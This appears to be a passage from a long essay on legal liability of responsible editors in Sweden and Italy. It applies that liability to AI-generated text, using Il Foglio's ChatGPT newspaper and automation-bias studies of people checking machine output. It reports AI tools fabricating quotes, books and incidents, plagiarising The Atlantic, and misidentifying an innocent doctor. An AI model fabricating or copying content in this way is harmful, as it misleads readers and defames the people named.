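A responsible editor who loses in court faces moderate penalties and costs. Ordinary defamation carries a fine, and gross defamation a fine or up to two years in prison. Losing in the Supreme Court alone cost Samnytt's editor 38,500 kronor for the journalist's legal costs and 14,420 for his own publicly funded defence, on top of the sentence and damages. Those sums would matter to most people, but a company could easily cover them for its editor.

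### The anonymous forum post

In 2002 the Stockholm district court convicted the editor of *Aftonbladet* over hate speech that an anonymous user had posted in a moderated forum on the paper's website. The court held that the crime was complete as soon as the post appeared, so the later dispute over whether the paper had removed it quickly enough made no difference. The editor received a conditional sentence and a fine.

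Pawlo, in *Bloody hard to run a forum in Sweden*, thought the ruling was probably correct in law but bad for debate. He was a lawyer who worked for *Aftonbladet*'s internet company, so he had an interest in the matter. He wrote that an editor can easily review five readers' letters for the printed paper, but not 5,000 posts to the same section online. If she were strictly liable for all of them, he argued, she would close the forum, and the discussion would move to less carefully run sites. He wanted users to answer for their own posts, and the editor to be liable only if she failed to remove a post after someone reported it to her.

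Like that post, an AI agent's text comes from outside the editorial staff, is one of a large number, and is hard for the editor to predict. Pawlo's solution only partly applies to agents, because it relies on a human user who can answer for the post. If the editor were liable only after receiving a notice, nobody would answer for what an agent wrote before then, unless the law made its operator liable.

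The constitutional rules now cover only websites whose contents outsiders cannot change, so an open comment section normally falls outside the editor's sole responsibility.

### An article from before her time

On 7 March 2006, *Dagens Nyheter* printed an article saying that a company's founder had been involved in three bankruptcies, and put it on dn.se. The article was still on the site when Gunilla Herlitz became the site's responsible editor on 1 November 2009. A man who said the article defamed him later sued her and the newspaper company for damages.

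Herlitz answered that she had never made a decision about the article. She said that the site held more material than anyone could survey and that she had no right to delete what was already stored. Before any jury looked at the article, the district court asked the Supreme Court whether she could be liable for it at all.

Högsta domstolen's *Mål nr Ö 3507-12* (2013) held that the editor *Dagens Nyheter* had named for dn.se was responsible for the whole site. Sole responsibility requires exactly one person to answer for each part of a website. An owner may name different editors for different parts, but *Dagens Nyheter* had named only one for all of dn.se.

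The court then asked when the offence takes place. Unlike a newspaper, which appears on one day, a website supplies an article for as long as the article stays up. The time limits supported this view, because the six months for prosecuting over a website began only when the material came down. Herlitz was therefore responsible for what the site supplied while she was editor, regardless of when it was stored.

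The court found that the editor had power over the article. Under the law, nothing could go into the database against the editor's will, and the court read this as including a right to remove material, even material that was there before she arrived. Because she could have removed the article, she could be liable for it. The court did not decide whether the article was defamatory.

Justice Göran Lambertz agreed with the result but added that, in practice, an editor would often have to answer for a very large amount of material that she knew nothing about and had no chance to check. He considered this unsuitable, partly because it would reduce sole responsibility to "a formal responsibility". He suggested that the time limit run from the day of publication, as it does for books and newspapers.

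The figures the big papers gave Schultz support him. Each day, *Dagens Nyheter* published about 160 items online, *Aftonbladet* about 300 and *Expressen* about 450. At five minutes an item, reading one day's output would take more than 13 hours at *Dagens Nyheter* and more than 37 at *Expressen*. A new editor of dn.se would need over two years of full-time work to read the previous year's 58,000 items. Herlitz had the power to remove any article but no practical way of knowing which ones to remove.

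Schultz nevertheless defends the court. He argues that the editor's liability has always followed from her control over the publication, whether or not she published the material herself. He compares her to someone who buys a shop where a television in the window plays an illegally violent film day and night. The buyer can't escape liability by saying that the film was already running. Schultz thinks the editor commits the offence herself by continuing to supply the article, although critics called the 2013 rule "inherited sin". Sweden gives the media unusually strong protection, and in return there is always somebody to hold liable.

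His comparison works for a shop with one television, but an owner with 58,000 might reasonably ask someone to tell her which one is showing the film.

There is also little evidence that the ruling did much harm. Schultz knew of no editor who had taken down old articles on a large scale for fear of liability. The Chancellor of Justice told the government in 2017 that the existing time limits had caused no significant problems. The office had prosecuted over older material in only a few cases, all for agitation against a population group, and thought none of the results objectionable. But private lawsuits like the one against Herlitz remained possible.

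### Liability that begins with a notice

The media companies wanted a fixed time limit. Parliament chose a compromise, which took effect on 1 January 2019. Once material has been online for more than a year, the Chancellor or the injured person can send the editor a notice that identifies the passage and explains in detail why it may be criminal. The editor is no longer liable if she removes the passage within two weeks, but if she leaves it up, she can be prosecuted or sued for damages as before. An editor who receives a summons without an earlier notice also gets two weeks to remove old material.

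In Sweden, a responsible editor is still fully liable for material less than a year old, but her liability for older material depends on notice. If a website has not appointed an editor, whoever is liable in her place cannot use this limit on liability, which gives owners another reason to appoint one.

*Underrättelser och yttrandefriheten*, a memorandum from the magazine publishers' association Sveriges Tidskrifter, describes the first two uses of the rule, in early 2019. The Chancellor sent notices about 98 items on Nordfront, a neo-Nazi website. Courts had already found most of the statements criminal, but the editor had left them up after his conviction. Notices work well in such cases because nobody has to guess whether the content is illegal.

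In the other, harder case, a news agency had sent out a short item saying that a bus driver had shown schoolchildren a pornographic film, when it was in fact a romantic film. Many papers published the item, and the Chancellor opened investigations into 16 of them and sent notices to five. No court had ruled on the item, and at least one notice said only that the investigation gave reason to suspect defamation. One mistake in the agency's item had left 16 editors facing investigation over text their papers had received ready-made. An AI model that repeats the same false claim for many customers could put the people those customers have named as responsible in a similar position.

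The association wanted a fixed time limit and dislikes the notice rule, but several of its objections are good. An editor on her first day still answers for the whole previous year. The rule can also reward the wrong person. Suppose a false claim has been on a website for two years. One editor finds and deletes it on 1 June without having received a notice, and she remains open to prosecution until 1 December. Another editor leaves the same claim up, gets a notice on 10 June and deletes it on 24 June. She cannot be prosecuted, even if she approved the article two years earlier.

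The injured person may then have nobody to prosecute but can still seek damages from the media company for ten years after the removal. Editors who want to stay out of court have good reason to delete an article when they receive a notice, and the association also fears that a future Chancellor will use notices to remove doubtful articles without risking defeat before a jury.

Judging by the reform, a named person can deal with complaints about output even when there is too much of it to check in advance. A company whose agent has written 50,000 product pages could require her to correct any false page within two weeks of being told about it. She would need the power to remove pages and enough time to judge complaints, which would take much less time than reading every page.

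Liability that begins with a notice works only if the output stays in one place and somebody notices it. The tenant in the hypothetical case might never have seen the letter that lost her the job, and deleting the agency's copy would not have got her reinstated. An agent that pays out money or wipes a mail server also does its harm before any notice could arrive. Such liability also gives nobody a reason to check the output beforehand. Sweden avoids this by keeping the editor fully liable for the first year, when most people read the article, but this makes her liable for more than she can read.

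### Buying protection with a name

Traditional media companies automatically get constitutional protection for their websites. Anyone else can apply for a publication certificate, which lasts ten years and requires a named responsible editor. Samnytt had such a certificate. By the end of 2025, certified databases slightly outnumbered those belonging to traditional media companies. The media authority decides permit cases, which include certificate applications, in 16 days on average.

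The certificate's benefits far outweigh the effort of getting one. They include the jury, the short time limits, the protection of sources and a ban on advance interference by the authorities. The holder can also be punished or made to pay damages for abusing free expression only under the constitutional rules, so ordinary privacy law largely does not apply. This has attracted businesses that sell personal data. Search services such as Lexbase, which let customers look up whether a private person has been in court for a crime, have used certificates to gain the same protection as a newspaper.

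The Freedom of the Press Act now allows ordinary laws to ban searchable collections of personal data about matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions, health or sex life, where the risk to privacy is particularly great. This exception does not cover criminal records. The government had proposed a similar one for search services about crimes, but, as Schultz recounts, parliament left it out after a campaign against it and passed the rest of the reform. An official inquiry on personal data and the constitutional media laws returned to the subject in 2024, according to a list of consultation papers from Sveriges Tidskrifter (2025).

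People can sue the editor of a criminal records database, but that is little help to someone listed in it who objects to the database itself. Each entry may be accurate and lawful under the constitutional rules, in which case the editor is not liable. An AI company could use a responsible-person rule in the same way if naming someone gave it relief from other laws. By naming one person, it would gain protection for everything its agents published.

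The arrangement also depends on good records. In September 2026 the trade magazine *Journalisten* reported that the legal news site Dagens Juridik had forgotten to renew its certificate, which had apparently expired that summer. Its follow-up, *Dagens Juridiks utgivningsbevis återfunnet* (2026), reported that the certificate had been found at the media authority and was valid until 2030. For a site that relies on a certificate, a real lapse would change who is liable for its articles and how well its sources are protected.

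### Text that no human wrote

No Swedish court appears to have ruled on AI-generated content under this system, but the existing rules would probably cover most such content in a newspaper. A periodical's editor is liable for what the paper publishes, whoever or whatever wrote it, and the law presumes that she knew what the text contained. If an agent invented a criminal record for a mayor and the paper printed it, the editor could not defend herself by blaming the agent. She would need to show reasonable grounds for the claim, and after the Samnytt judgment, the fact that a model produced it would be a weak ground.

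*Yttrandefrihetsgrundlagen* defines a database as a collection of information stored for automated processing, which fits chatbots less well than saved articles. An article that an agent wrote and the paper saved on its site is clearly stored information. A chatbot on the same site composes its answer only when a reader asks, and the reader's question helps shape it. It is uncertain whether the editor would be legally responsible for that answer.

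AI systems outside the newspaper can also turn a lawful article into a false accusation. Journalisten's *Googles AI hängde ut oskyldig läkare som brösttafsare* (2026) describes how Google's AI used a *Skånska Dagbladet* article and identified an innocent doctor as the man who had groped patients. The article, published in August, said that a doctor who had worked at a health centre in southern Sweden had lost his licence after several incidents. The paper's former responsible editor, Lena Philipson, called the misidentification a problem for the paper's credibility. A responsible editor answers for the contents of her own publication, so the paper's editor would presumably not be liable for Google's version, and the innocent doctor would have to take the matter up with Google.

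The nearest Nordic decision about AI in a newspaper's own pages comes from Norway's press council, which applies ethical rules and is not a court. *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* (Journalisten, 2026) reports that the council ruled against the online newspaper *Nettavisen* for attributing to Anja Bakken Riise, a former head of an environmental organisation, a quotation that an AI tool had made up.

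## Italy's editors and a newspaper written by AI

Under Article 57 of Italy's penal code, a *direttore responsabile* (responsible editor) commits an offence by failing to exercise the control needed to prevent crimes from being committed through the paper. This liability is fault-based, so the prosecutor has to show that the editor was careless, whereas Swedish law presumes that an editor knew what she published. Naming an editor does not release the writer from liability.

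Italy tried harsher versions first. The press edict of 1848 relied on a *gerente responsabile*, a manager much like the French one, who took no part in the newspaper's real work. The penal code of 1930 moved liability to the actual editor, but made him guilty simply for holding the post. Judges began to require carelessness anyway, and in 1956 the constitutional court asked parliament to revise the text accordingly. The Senato della Repubblica's *Modificazioni alle disposizioni del Codice penale relative ai reati commessi* (1957) contains the new wording, which became law in 1958.

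### What the prosecutor has to prove

Suppose an Italian paper prints the false story that a mayor stole from the poor fund. The prosecutor must show that printing it was a crime, because otherwise there was no crime for the editor to prevent. The prosecutor must also show that the editor skipped a check a careful editor would have made, and that this let the story into the paper. *Responsabilità direttore giornale per omesso controllo* (Catalisano, 2018) sets out the view that the editor's offence is the failure to check, which results in the defamation, and not "careless defamation".

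An editor who read the story, knew it was false and printed it falls outside Article 57. He is an accomplice to the defamation and faces the full penalty, while a careless editor has his penalty reduced by up to a third. This seems to give editors a small reward for leaving a risky page unread, as some of Gerland's German editors did, but Article 57 still punishes them for it.

The company can't avoid paying damages by hiring an editor with no money. Under the 1948 press law, reprinted in the Ordine dei giornalisti del Veneto's *Disposizioni sulla stampa*, the owner of the publication is jointly liable for them with whoever committed the offence.

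### A paper too large to read

In 1976 a Milan court trying the editors of two national weeklies, *La Domenica del Corriere* and *Panorama*, doubted that Article 57 was fair to them, because it demanded the same control from every editor, whatever the size of the paper. The editor of a small local paper can read everything and check most of it with a few phone calls, while the editor of a large national one has dozens of writers and several editions, as well as duties to the owner, the staff and the advertisers.

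The Milan court also saw a problem with excusing editors because of the size of their papers. The editors of all the biggest papers would go unpunished, and the people they defamed would lose the law's protection.

The constitutional court (Corte costituzionale) upheld the rule in *Sentenza 198/1982* (1982). It reasoned that the law needs one person whom anybody can identify at once, and that the editor is better placed than anyone else to follow the whole paper. The judges thought that naming a separate editor for each section, as Gerland had recommended, would cause its own problems because a newspaper is a single publication. They conceded that one person might struggle to control a large paper, but called this a practical inconvenience that parliament could fix if it wished.

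The editor is not liable if an accident, physical force or an unavoidable mistake prevented him from checking, and the trial court must decide in each case whether he was at fault. So the newspaper's size alone doesn't excuse him, but it can help show that he did what he could.

The judgment's main weakness is that it doesn't describe what a careful editor of a large paper does, so an editor learns the standard only at his trial and can't plan around it. One critic, whom Pace quotes in *Riflessioni sul c.d. caso Sallusti* (2013), said the duty was so unachievable that it becomes a form of strict liability.

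The Milan court's dilemma is worse with AI agents. A company's agent might publish 5,000 local news items a day under one named editor. If the volume excuses her, the company can gain immunity by publishing more. If it doesn't, she is liable for things she could not have read, and the fault requirement means little. A court could avoid this dilemma by locating the fault in her earlier decision to publish more than anyone could check. That seems to me the most sensible reading of a duty of control, but the 1982 judgment does not go that far.

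Some Italian senators proposed a much lighter duty in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disegno di legge N. 139*, which would have punished an editor only for failing to identify the author of a criminal article. This rule resembles the Belgian one and would fit AI agents just as badly. Parliament did not adopt the bill.

In a related case, the editor of *Gazzetta del Sud* was a member of parliament and therefore had immunity. The 1948 law required a paper with such an editor to name a deputy who would be liable in his place. A judge in Messina objected that the deputy would be liable for the editor's decisions without having the editor's powers. The government's lawyers replied that the deputy must have the right to stop an offence, or the duty would make no sense. The constitutional court sent the case back without settling the matter, because parliament had meanwhile made refusing to print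 a correction an administrative offence.

### From print to websites

For years Article 57 did not cover online newspapers. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, reasoned that the 1948 law defines "press" in terms of printed copies, which a website does not produce. Criminal courts may not extend a law by analogy against the accused. Melzi d'Eril (2024) considers this decision historic because the court had never before directly addressed the question.

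The court's fifth criminal section later reversed this position, holding that the editor of an online newspaper can commit the offence, as Vimercati describes in *Il revirement della Cassazione*. Amerio (2019) discusses another case in which the court rejected an online editor's appeal. But the Milan appeal court refused to apply Article 57 to four online editors, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Legge fascista sulla responsabilità del direttore decade in Corte d'appello a Milano*. Blitz Quotidiano is hostile to the law, which is unsurprising because its own editor was one of the four.

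The dispute matters for AI agents because the ban on analogy would apply to them too. Unlike an online newspaper, an agent that writes to employers on behalf of a letting agency doesn't even resemble a printed newspaper. Parliament would have to create a new offence to make somebody criminally responsible for the agent's letters, because Italian judges could not extend Article 57 to cover them.

### What the Strasbourg court accepted

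Maurizio Belpietro edited the daily *Il Giornale* when it printed a senator's article defaming prosecutors in Palermo. Italian courts convicted him of failing to check it. Melzi d'Eril (2013) reports a suspended sentence of four months in prison and damages totalling 110,000 euros.

Belpietro complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this violated his freedom of expression. In *Affaire Belpietro c. Italie* (2013), the court accepted that a state may hold an editor criminally liable for failing to control what his paper prints, even when the article's author is a senator. A senator may have immunity for what he writes, but if the editor shared it, newspapers could print any defamatory statement signed by a politician.

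The judges objected only to the prison sentence. Their earlier case law allowed prison for press offences in exceptional circumstances, such as incitement to violence. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law, Belpietro's case was not exceptional because he had essentially been guilty of insufficient control over a defamatory article. The court unanimously found a violation even though the sentence had been suspended. It awarded him 10,000 euros plus 5,000 for costs, far less than the damages in the Italian case.

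In *Belpietro v Italy*, Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2013) praised the ruling and hoped that Italy would abolish prison for defamation altogether. Two weeks after the judgment, Milan's chief prosecutor told his office to follow it, Blitz Quotidiano reported in *No carcere ai giornalisti, Milano adotta la sentenza Ue su Maurizio Belpietro*.

According to ECHR Case Law, a site that summarises Strasbourg judgments, a court convicted another editor, Alessandro Sallusti, in 2009 of failing to check one article and of aggravated defamation over another, and fined him. In 2011 an appeal court replaced the fine with 14 months in prison and tripled the damages to 30,000 euros. He was serving the sentence under house arrest when Italy's president commuted it to a fine in December 2012.

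Pace points out that Sallusti was sentenced for both defamation and failing to check, which are different offences, so the many people outraged that an editor could go to prison only for carelessness had misread the case. The European Court of Human Rights (2019) nevertheless found that the prison sentence violated his freedom of expression. The limit on prison therefore protects editors found guilty of defamation as well as those who only failed to check.

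In 2020, Italy's constitutional court gave parliament a year to reform the law, and parliament did nothing. In judgment 150 of 2021, the court struck down the press law provision that made prison compulsory when a defamatory article alleged a specific fact. Judges can still impose prison under the penal code, but only in exceptionally serious cases, such as those involving incitement to hatred or violence. An editor who merely failed to check an article should hardly ever face prison, so he now mostly risks a criminal record and financial liability, which his employer can cover.

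### Careful editors pay too

Most complaints don't lead to a conviction. In 2016 Ossigeno per l'Informazione, an Italian press-freedom monitor, published justice ministry data showing nearly 6,000 press defamation cases a year. About 5,100 ended in dismissal or acquittal and about 475 in conviction, 155 of them with a prison sentence. These figures cover press defamation generally, so they don't give a conviction rate for editors under Article 57. They also predate the 2021 judgment, which probably reduced the number of prison sentences.

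Even a case that ends well can take years. Sallusti was tried again over articles published in *Il Giornale* in September 2012. In May 2017 the trial court in Cagliari convicted only the journalist. The appeal court then convicted Sallusti too, for failing to check the articles. The Corte di Cassazione's *Sent. Sez. 5 Num. 13069 Anno 2021* (2021) followed a hearing in February 2021, more than eight years after the articles appeared.

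In an invented example, a careful editor faces ten complaints over several years and wins them all. Each costs 4,000 euros to defend, so she pays 40,000. A careless editor faces twelve and loses two, which cost him 15,000 euros each in fines and damages. He pays 48,000 for lawyers and 30,000 for the lost cases, a total of 78,000. Being careful saves 38,000 euros, so it is financially worthwhile only if checking costs less than that.

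If legal fees double, the careful editor's costs double to 80,000 euros, while the careless one pays 126,000. Being careful saves only 8,000 euros more than it did before. Expensive, slow proceedings mainly make people reluctant to become editors, or to print anything about a politician who tends to sue, because a true article about him can cost as much to defend as a false one.

The same would happen to anyone named as responsible for an AI agent, unless courts could dismiss weak complaints quickly. A large company could absorb the cost more easily than the owner of a small website, who is often also its editor and could not afford it.

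### A newspaper made with ChatGPT

On 18 March 2025 the Italian daily *Il Foglio* began a month-long experiment called Il Foglio AI, a four-page supplement with articles, headlines and summaries written by ChatGPT. According to 9colonne's *Italy's Il Foglio will be the first newspaper made entirely by AI*, the plan was for 22 news pieces and three editorials. That was a lot of extra text for the paper's staff of 22 to answer for.

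Claudio Cerasa, the editor, ran the AI edition himself and explained the routine in Il Foglio (2025) at the end of the first week. The staff met at noon to discuss the next day's paper, and some of their ideas went to the AI edition. Cerasa gave ChatGPT a topic, a precise question, the paper's line, a style and a length. He left errors in if there were only a few, and changed the article if there were too many. The pages went to press at nine in the evening.

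Two journalists checked the facts, The Washington Post reported in *When machines write the news and humans spot the mistakes* (2025). They removed invented news but left minor errors and bad writing, because Cerasa wanted readers to see the limitations of AI. If the two had split 25 texts between them and worked on nothing else from noon until nine, they would have had about 43 minutes to check each one. In practice they had much less, because the AI had to write the articles first.

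Accounts of the editing differ. *The Experiment* (2025), in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes Cerasa as mostly hands-off and reports that he never refined ChatGPT's results, only dropping the worst. Cerasa himself describes repeated rewrites, including a column he sent back for the third time. His version is more likely because he was there and the detail is specific.

In Il Foglio's *A one-month experiment* (2025), Cerasa described ChatGPT's mistakes. It invented antisemitic incidents. Asked to explain French culture through the bestseller lists, it used old lists and made up books. It wrote about Donald Trump as though he were still campaigning, and the paper had to ask for a correction nearly every day. Cerasa also counted political disagreement as a fault, and had an editorial on the Mercosur trade agreement redone because it opposed the agreement and the paper did not.

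The same article includes mistakes that ChatGPT listed when asked for its funniest ones, such as a sun that rises in the west. The list is poor evidence, because a model can easily invent mistakes in response to such a request.

Everybody missed one error, an article on "situationships" (undefined romantic relationships) that copied passages from *The Atlantic*. Cerasa had asked ChatGPT to start from the American article and add something, and he told *The Washington Post* that it "basically did a copy and paste". A fact-checker might not notice, because copied sentences can be accurate.

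Nobody published a count of errors per article, so the experiment's error rate is unknown. Cerasa also had reason to treat the mistakes as entertaining, because the project brought the paper worldwide attention and, by his own figures, newsstand sales rose 60% on the first day.

He concluded that ChatGPT was good at summarising documents, reviewing books and, to his surprise, irony. It could not find a source or break a story, and it always did as he asked, whereas a journalist might tell him that his idea was wrong. Replacing reporters with ChatGPT removes a check that newspapers take for granted, because a reporter can refuse to write something false before it reaches the responsible editor.

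Cerasa kept the project but made it weekly, because the daily edition was "beautiful but unmanageable, too exhausting". The exhausting part was presumably the work people did, since ChatGPT took almost no time to do the writing.

### The editor as author

Leaving errors in on purpose could be risky under Italian law. A wrong date is harmless, but printing the wrong name in an article about a crime accuses an innocent person. An editor who noticed the mistake and printed it anyway could not plead carelessness, and would probably be charged with defamation rather than the lesser offence in Article 57.

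Article 57 is also written for cases where someone other than the editor wrote the article. At Il Foglio AI, the articles carried no byline, only a note that AI had produced them, and Cerasa chose the topic, argument and tone. He once asked the AI to attack a new book by the columnist Beppe Severgnini without reading it. Severgnini took it well and replied with a text written by ChatGPT. If he had sued, a court might reasonably have treated Cerasa as the author.

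Il Foglio's *Notes to Mattarella on the relationship between journalism and AI* (2026), an AI-generated open letter to Italy's president, states the newspaper's position that the byline, the responsibility and the decision to publish all remain human. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts AI text from its labelling duty if someone reviews it and takes editorial responsibility, though Il Foglio labels its AI articles anyway.

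The experiment has now lasted more than a year and a half. In *Eine Zeitung aus Italien veröffentlicht seit 2025 KI-generierte Texte*, Waibel (2026) interviewed Cerasa for the German daily *taz* about the AI texts in Il Foglio's print edition. Il Foglio (2026) then had its AI review the interview. According to the review, every article still starts with a prompt from the editor, and the AI still makes things up when the prompt is vague. In November, the website menu above Bucci's *I dati del nostro cervello diventano una risorsa per l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) still listed a section for Il Foglio AI.

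Unlike straw editors, Cerasa could refuse any article, had time to look at it, and had his name on the paper. With two journalists helping, he could answer for a few dozen AI texts a day much as he did for his staff's articles, although some errors got through. This is useful evidence that naming an editor can work for AI text at the volume a newspaper publishes.

The experiment is weak evidence about agents because ChatGPT did not choose what to cover, contact anyone or publish anything, and it stopped after each article until Cerasa asked for another. An agent that finds its own topics and posts its own articles would remove the step at which he exercised most of his control. The newsroom also caught many errors because its journalists already knew the facts, such as who won the American election.

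The paper has since moved away from that advantage. Reuters reported in *Italian newspaper gives free rein to AI, admires its irony* (2025) that Cerasa planned to use AI for occasional articles on subjects where his staff had no expertise, beginning with astronomy. AI is most useful to a small paper on such subjects, but they are also the ones on which its editor is least able to check the work. Matthias had the same objection to requiring an expert to verify each cancer diagnosis. An error about astronomy is unlikely to defame anybody, but the same practice in medicine or finance would leave the editor responsible for articles that nobody at the paper could judge.

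## Experiments on people who check machine output

Since the 1990s, psychologists have counted how many errors people miss when they check machine output, in experiments where the researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong. Nobody made such a count for the two fact-checkers at Il Foglio.

Naming a person to answer for an agent makes sense as a check only if a competent reviewer notices most of what is wrong with an output and checks more carefully because she is responsible for it. Researchers have tested the first condition much more thoroughly than the second.

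### A cockpit with a fallible assistant

Early research concerned aircraft, which had more automation than most workplaces. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students flew a simulated plane. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a study of this design with 80 students. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when the plane passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and the map never did.

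There were 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six of them, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these. Students without it missed 0.18. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

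Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On those totals, an airline would be right to keep the aid. But most of the remaining errors were the machine's own, and those are the errors a named person is there to catch.

In a second study, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors with 144 students. Telling students that they *must* verify every instruction, rather than that they *could*, had no significant effect. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen also had no significant effect, nor did giving the pilot a co-pilot who shared the duty to monitor. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so their position seems similar to that of a second signatory who has her own job to do. Explaining the two kinds of error that people make with such aids, and how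 to avoid them, did help. Students who received this explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid did not flag.

A company policy that tells the named person to verify everything is therefore of little use on its own, and a rule requiring two signatures may not be much better.

### Answerable for what?

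None of these students had to justify what they did. In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) could find only two published experiments that made people accountable while they worked with automation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran one of these experiments in 2000, again with students and simulated flights. They treated accountability as "pressure to attend to more information", a phrase Wilkins quotes, and varied what the students were accountable for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same effect. Students seemed to miss events because their attention lapsed, and to follow wrong instructions partly because they ignored the other instruments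 and partly because they believed the aid was more likely to be right than they were.

This is the best experimental evidence in favour of naming someone, but it depends on that person being accountable for accuracy, a condition employers can easily break. Suppose the law makes an employee liable for false statements in an agent's letters, while her manager measures how quickly she clears the queue. She may never face a court, but she sees her manager every Monday, so the pressure to work fast may outweigh the pressure to check carefully.

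The other experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

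Wilkins then tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a computer game alongside an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with the agent and got different scores, but the combined score of player and agent did not differ significantly. The players who expected an interview also did not report feeling significantly better prepared to justify themselves. Wilkins called the results inconclusive.

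None of these participants held the job they were simulating. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), put professional pilots through simulated flights with the same kinds of planted error. Imposed accountability made no significant difference, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable, so the finding doesn't show that an employer can produce the feeling by putting somebody's name on a form. Professional pilots may also already feel about as accountable as they can, in which case a rule would do more for people in jobs without a culture of accountability.

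The pilots sometimes remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. Under fault-based liability, a court asks the named person what she checked. She might answer sincerely and be wrong, so a log of which files she opened and for how long would be better evidence than her memory.

### When accountability improves judgment

There is much more research on accountability without machines. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed when accountability reduces a bias, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse. It concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know, that cares about accuracy, and that cares more about how they reached a decision than about how it turned out. Philip Tetlock told Government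 Executive in 2017, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

A responsible editor meets the condition on timing when she starts. In Sweden, for example, she accepts the post in writing before she can be held responsible for an issue. But once an article is published and somebody complains, she has her own decision to defend, and Tetlock says that people must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Liability that begins with a notice has the same weakness if the complaint goes to the person who approved the output, so it would be better to send it to a colleague who did not approve it.

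The condition that the audience's views be unknown is harder to meet. An editor, for example, knows her publisher's opinions very well, and when people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Someone a company names to answer for its agent is in much the same position. If her employer mainly wants the agent to keep running, accountability to that employer could make her checks worse.

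The French rule of 1828 judged the editor entirely on the outcome, while the Prussian rule and Italy's Article 57 are close to Lerner and Tetlock's recommendation to judge the process. The economic case for strict liability is that it gives the editor a reason to spend money on checking. The laboratory findings do not refute this, because they concern how well she thinks while checking.

### Doctors with wrong advice

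Most of the recent trials with planted errors are in medicine, and they broadly follow the design of an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists in that experiment rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

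The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept, so the figures measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often it would harm patients.

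The fluent prose of language models' advice might make their errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

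Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Physicians with the unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice. These figures are averages over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If performance on those three was unaffected, the loss on the other three must have been about twice the average.

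The physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it could not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice helped a great deal, but incorrect advice made participants less accurate than people who had no advice.

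Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with the public on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Both groups did better on such questions without a suggestion from the AI. When the AI gave its reasons in writing, the two groups no longer differed significantly. A simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much stronger protective effect of training, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few residents.

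A company should choose a named person who knows the subject. A lettings lawyer would do better than a retired clerk like Mr Hale, but would still be wrong quite often, specifically when the agent's answer was wrong but confidently worded.

In a trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This does not show how often doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, but it is evidence against the fear that busy doctors will simply paste in what a machine gives them.

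### Law students who did better with AI

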